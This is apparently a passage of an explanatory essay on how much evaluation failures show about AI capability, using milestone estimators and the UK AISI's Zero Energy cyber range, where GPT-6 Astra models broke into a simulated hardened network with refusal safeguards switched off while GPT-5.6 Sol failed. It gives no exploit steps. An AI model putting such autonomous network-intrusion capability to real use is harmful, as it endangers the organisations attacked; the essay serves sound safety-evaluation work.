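The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the milestones. If the forty runs had been attempts at the whole task, their failure would have shown only that the success rate was below 8.8%. Showing that it was below one in 16,600 would have taken about 61,000 failed attempts. The milestone method uses assumptions about how the steps combine in place of those additional runs.

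Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer depends on what happens to its progress after a failure:

| After a failure | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the beginning | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof | Attempts at a milestone |
| The agent keeps its progress | 10 | Attempts at a milestone |
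| The agent starts again from the beginning | 166 | Complete trials |

(A complete trial runs from the beginning until the agent either fails or finishes, so it can include up to four attempts.)

An agent that starts again each time needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. With a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, the agent that keeps its progress has a 0.8% chance of finishing in 10 attempts and a chance above 99.9% in 169. The same forty failures can therefore be reassuring or nearly useless as evidence, depending on whether the agent can save its work. Real software agents often can, since files usually survive a failed command, so the limit of 10 attempts is probably more accurate for many computer tasks.

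Even the limit of 10 depends on several assumptions. The agent must pass the milestones in order, without skipping any or finding another route. Its chance at each milestone must never rise above the rate in the test, whatever has happened before. This means that the agent must not learn from its failures, and that the prepared starting points must be no harder than the situations it would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this link between the test and real use the transport assumption, and the milestone runs don't test it.

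Højmark and colleagues had already found problems with DeepMind's estimators in 2024. They ran ten small tasks 100 times each, mostly with GPT-4o, and compared the milestone estimates with the actual success rates. The estimates were generally accurate when success meant passing every milestone in the expected order. When any correct final answer counted as success, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks. On one, a calculation about freon gas, the milestone estimate was 56%, but the model succeeded 91% of the time. Models sometimes skipped a step, guessed an intermediate result or solved the problem in a way the designers hadn't expected.

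When a model never passed a milestone, DeepMind instead measured how much help the model needed. A human expert went down a ranked list of the model's suggested next steps and picked the first one that seemed likely to make progress. Each step counted as at least one bit of help, even when the expert picked the top suggestion. Each bit halves the estimated chance of success, so adding ten trivial steps to a task would divide the estimate by about a thousand while making the task hardly any harder.

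A shared cause of success would undermine the milestone calculation even if there were only one route. Suppose a model has everything it needs, such as a working tool or a helpful instruction, on 8.8% of occasions. It passes every milestone on those occasions and none on the others. If each test run is a separate occasion, ten failures at each of four milestones would be as likely as if the milestones were independent. But the model would complete the whole task 8.8% of the time, rather than once in 16,600 trials.

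## What a failed attack on a simulated network showed about safety

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into computer networks without human help, using simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a made-up company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. A record like Sol's puts an upper bound on a model's success rate, but a company or regulator that used it to argue that the model is not dangerous would need more than that bound to support the argument.

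### Three models on one network

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find.

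| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work. Refusals are therefore an unlikely reason for Sol's failures. The models had no internet access, and the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details but effectively started as intruders with a foothold inside the network.

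The extra access and the missing defenders make the Astra results less impressive, because a real intruder has to get in first and then avoid notice. They also make Sol's failure look worse, because the test was easier than AISI had planned.

### What Sol's failures ruled out

AISI probably ran Sol in the same round of tests as Astra, for comparison. Thesis9 says that the range was beaten the first time AISI used it, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls Sol the "control model". So although Sol came out in July 2026, before either Astra model, its zero probably hadn't reassured anyone before Astra succeeded. We can still ask what someone who had seen only Sol's results could have concluded.

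Sol's failures alone would not even have shown that Sol was too weak. AISI had planted no route, so the network might have had no way in, in which case every model would have failed. The Astra runs served as a positive control, which Kaur recommends for red-teaming, and showed that the task was possible and that the test worked. They also showed that Sol's failures were no reassurance about newer models.

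Thesis9 gives the number of runs for each Astra model but not for Sol, so we can't calculate an upper bound on Sol's success rate. If Sol had 12 independent runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the 95% upper bound would be 22%. With five runs it would be 45%. Even 22% is far too high to show that Sol can't break in, because at that rate an attacker who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

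Comparing the models takes far fewer runs. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes put a 95% lower bound of 76% on its success rate. A model with that rate would fail three times in a row only 1.4% of the time. So Sol is almost certainly worse than GPT-6 Astra at this task under these conditions, even if AISI ran it only a few times.

### Placing the models between two networks

The closest comparison is The Last Ones, an easier range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and that GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

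Treating each network as a single item, the log odds of success give each model's distance from it in logits:

| Model | From The Last Ones | From Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 0.85 below | more than 0.85 below |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 below | more than 0.85 below |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 0.41 above | unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unknown | at least 1.26 below, if it had 12 runs |
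| GPT-6 Astra | unknown | at least 1.16 above |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | unknown | at least 1.26 above |

(The distances from The Last Ones are rough. Three successes in ten are compatible with success rates from 9% to 61%.)

AISI didn't run Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 on Zero Energy. Their places in the last column are based only on AISI's judgement that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones. AISI can't quantify the difference, and it can't be estimated from the results either, because no model has had mixed results on Zero Energy. The results show only that its difficulty is above Sol's ability and below GPT-6 Astra's.

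This leaves a wide range for Sol's ability. If Sol is at least as able as GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and the two simulated networks are 5 logits apart in difficulty, the range spans 4.6 logits. Sol would finish The Last Ones 30% of the time at the bottom of that range and 98% of the time at the top.

The two networks may also require partly different skills. According to Thesis9, the Astra models treated Zero Energy as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A model might follow a planted route well without being able to do this kind of research.

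Partial progress can help in estimating the ability of a model that never finishes, but it can also mislead. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones over its ten attempts in April. Its three successes account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so its seven failures averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. By step count alone, Opus 4.6's attempts looked much like the failed attempts of Mythos Preview, which finished three times in ten. Progress is harder to score on Zero Energy because a network with no planted route has no fixed list of steps.

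### From failures to a claim of inability

An evaluator who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to show that the model rarely succeeds in the test and that the test drew out the model's best performance. The evaluator also has to link the test to the real task and limit the claim to the model and budget tested, and each of these four steps can fail separately.

The small number of runs is the easiest limitation to fix. At the two Astra models' median costs, the 299 failures needed to show a success rate below 1% would cost between $50,000 and $128,000, which a government institute could afford. Failed runs may cost more, since they tend to use up the whole budget. But all 299 runs would target the same network, so one fault in the setup could affect them all.

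It is harder to verify that a test has drawn out a model's best performance. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs, but its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have failed all 12. The upper bound of 22% on its success rate would have been correct for five-hour runs, but with more time its success rate is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra was slower, and a limit of 42 hours would have turned at least six of its 11 successes into failures. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

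Software settings can matter as much as time. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games, and no leading model on its public leaderboard had got past the first level of one of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model Sol solved all six levels of that game with two settings enabled. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed its history when that history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but Sol did solve the levels, so the failures on the leaderboard did not show a limit on its ability.

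When a model fails, it is useful to check whether more computing power still helps. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. Failures at that limit are therefore weak evidence about what the model could do with more tokens. Failure is stronger evidence when a model has stopped making progress, but why it stopped matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, a human attacker could take over that part.

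Sol's failure doesn't show that it would fail against an ordinary company, because real targets may be easier than the test. Although the test had no active defenders, most companies probably have weaker defences than Zero Energy, and GPT-5.5 had already beaten a weakly defended network. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network is harder to navigate but offers more ways in.

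Under OpenAI's definition, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says the Astra results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because either ability is enough. Ruling the rating out would require evidence against both, and a failed attack on one simulated network is evidence mainly about the second. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, as "High".

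Even a sound claim about one version of a model may not apply to the next. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. A newer version with the same name completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The problem is worse for downloadable models because anyone can modify them after the test.

### Failing an easy step

Some failures are much stronger evidence of inability than a failure on Zero Energy. Suppose that every way of completing a task includes one simple step, such as running a command and reading the result. The model can't complete the task more often than it completes the step:

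P(task) ≤ P(step)

An upper bound on the success rate for the step is therefore also an upper bound for the task, and for every other task that requires the step. Easy steps are also cheap to test. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, which would pay for a thousand attempts at the step if each cost $2. A thousand independent failures would put the success rate for the whole task below 0.3%, compared with 22% for twelve failures at the task itself.

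If the step and the task depend on the same ability, failing the step is even stronger evidence. For example, if a step has difficulty 0 and the complete task has difficulty 4, ten failures at the task put the model's success rate on it below 26%. Ten failures at the step put the model's ability below −1.05, and a model at −1.05 would complete the task only 0.6% of the time. Testing the task directly would take about 470 failures to establish the same 0.6% limit.

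Easy steps also leave fewer other explanations for a failure. A model can fail a 15-hour task because it runs out of time or makes one bad decision near the end. Those explanations are less plausible when it fails a one-minute step a thousand times, though a broken tool could still be the cause.

The argument fails if the model can avoid the step. The upper bound on the task is then the bound on the step plus the chance of success by any other route. If that chance is 5%, the bound is 5.3% even after a thousand failures at the step. Evaluators can easily overlook a route. On Zero Energy, the Astra models found ways in that AISI hadn't planted, even though security experts had reviewed the design. If those experts had listed the necessary steps, the list might well have been wrong.

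The argument also fails when the model has outside help, because someone else can do the step it can't. The April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower by getting stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the attempt never properly tested its skill on the industrial ones. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. An attacker who already had access to those systems could have skipped the office-computer sections.

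Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* also points out that a threat can usually arise from several combinations of capabilities, and that a model poses the risk if it has any one of those combinations. Suppose an attack could be carried out with skills A and B, B and C, or A and C. Proving that a model lacks A rules out two of these combinations, but the model could still use B and C.

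There is little room to argue that Sol is safe on the grounds that it can't do the easy steps, because it does many of them well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol's average success rate on small, separate challenges was 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its failures on Zero Energy more likely came from difficulty combining such skills over many hours, or from the original research that the network required. A better setup or a human partner might help with either. Sol was weaker at evading detection, at 51%, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 52%, so a version of Zero Energy with active defenders might show a smaller gap between them.

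### Difficulty ladders

An evaluator can test a model on tasks at several levels of difficulty instead of relying on a single step. Irregular proposes calculating the success rate at each level and finding the hardest level at which that rate stays above a chosen threshold, such as 10%. A zero at the hardest level is then easier to interpret, because the levels below show whether the model came close. A model that passes half the tasks one level down may need only a small improvement, while one that fails three levels in a row probably needs a large one.

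AISI also sorts its tasks into four levels, based on how much security experience a person would need. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 25 are at apprentice level and only eight at expert level. A score of zero at expert level matters most for safety, but it is based on the fewest tasks. It can also go out of date quickly. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

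Irregular's own results show another difficulty. On its FrontierCyber test, Sol and GPT-6 Astra had these success rates:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Irregular expects success rates to fall as tasks get harder, but Sol's rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Its failures on the easy tasks did not predict how it would do on the hard ones. The difficulty labels may reflect what people find difficult, or each level may have too few tasks to give stable rates.

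The level a model reaches also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, both models reach the Hard level, although GPT-6 Astra was more than four times as successful as Sol on the easy tasks. With a threshold of 20%, GPT-6 Astra still reaches Hard, but Sol doesn't reach even the lowest level. Publishing the whole row avoids this problem and takes little more space than publishing one level.

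Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Within months, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two findings are compatible, because the targets differed and AISI's setup error gave the model a head start. But AISI's result showed that the model's score of zero in Irregular's test did not reflect a general limit on its ability to attack hardened networks.

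### Whether failures can support a claim of safety

According to Thesis9, AISI says its results on Zero Energy are "a floor, not a ceiling". On this view, evaluations can only give lower limits on capability. A success proves that a model can do something under the test's conditions, but no evaluator can try every setup, so someone with more time or better tools might still succeed where the test recorded a failure. The five-hour limit and the ARC-AGI-3 game both support this view, and so does AISI's own forecast. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

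Taken strictly, though, this view would prevent anyone from ruling out any danger from any model, even GPT-2. GPT-2 failed most of METR's seconds-long tasks and could not take in enough text to work with agent software. Nobody needs to run it on Zero Energy to know that it would fail, because every route through the network requires long sequences of commands and GPT-2 can't manage the start of one. Someone could build a system around GPT-2 that could attack the network, but then the danger would come from the rest of the system.

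The evidence about Sol is much weaker, because Sol had most of the separate skills, the test may have given it too little time, and a newer model from the same company succeeded every time. If Sol had 12 independent runs, its record supports a claim such as "with AISI's tools and budget, starting from a foothold inside this network, Sol succeeds less than 22% of the time". That could still be useful to someone deciding whether to release Sol or wait for more tests, but it is a far weaker claim than "Sol cannot attack a hardened network".

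Companies have to make such decisions before the evidence is complete, so it matters whether they must show that a model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out a Critical capability. If a company has to rule out the capability, a few failures don't clear a model, but enough failures on easy and necessary steps could.

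AISI's next version of Zero Energy should make failures easier to interpret. It will test models separately from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If a model succeeded from the inside but always failed from the outside, that would show that the network was solvable and the tools worked. Its failures would be much clearer evidence that getting in was difficult.
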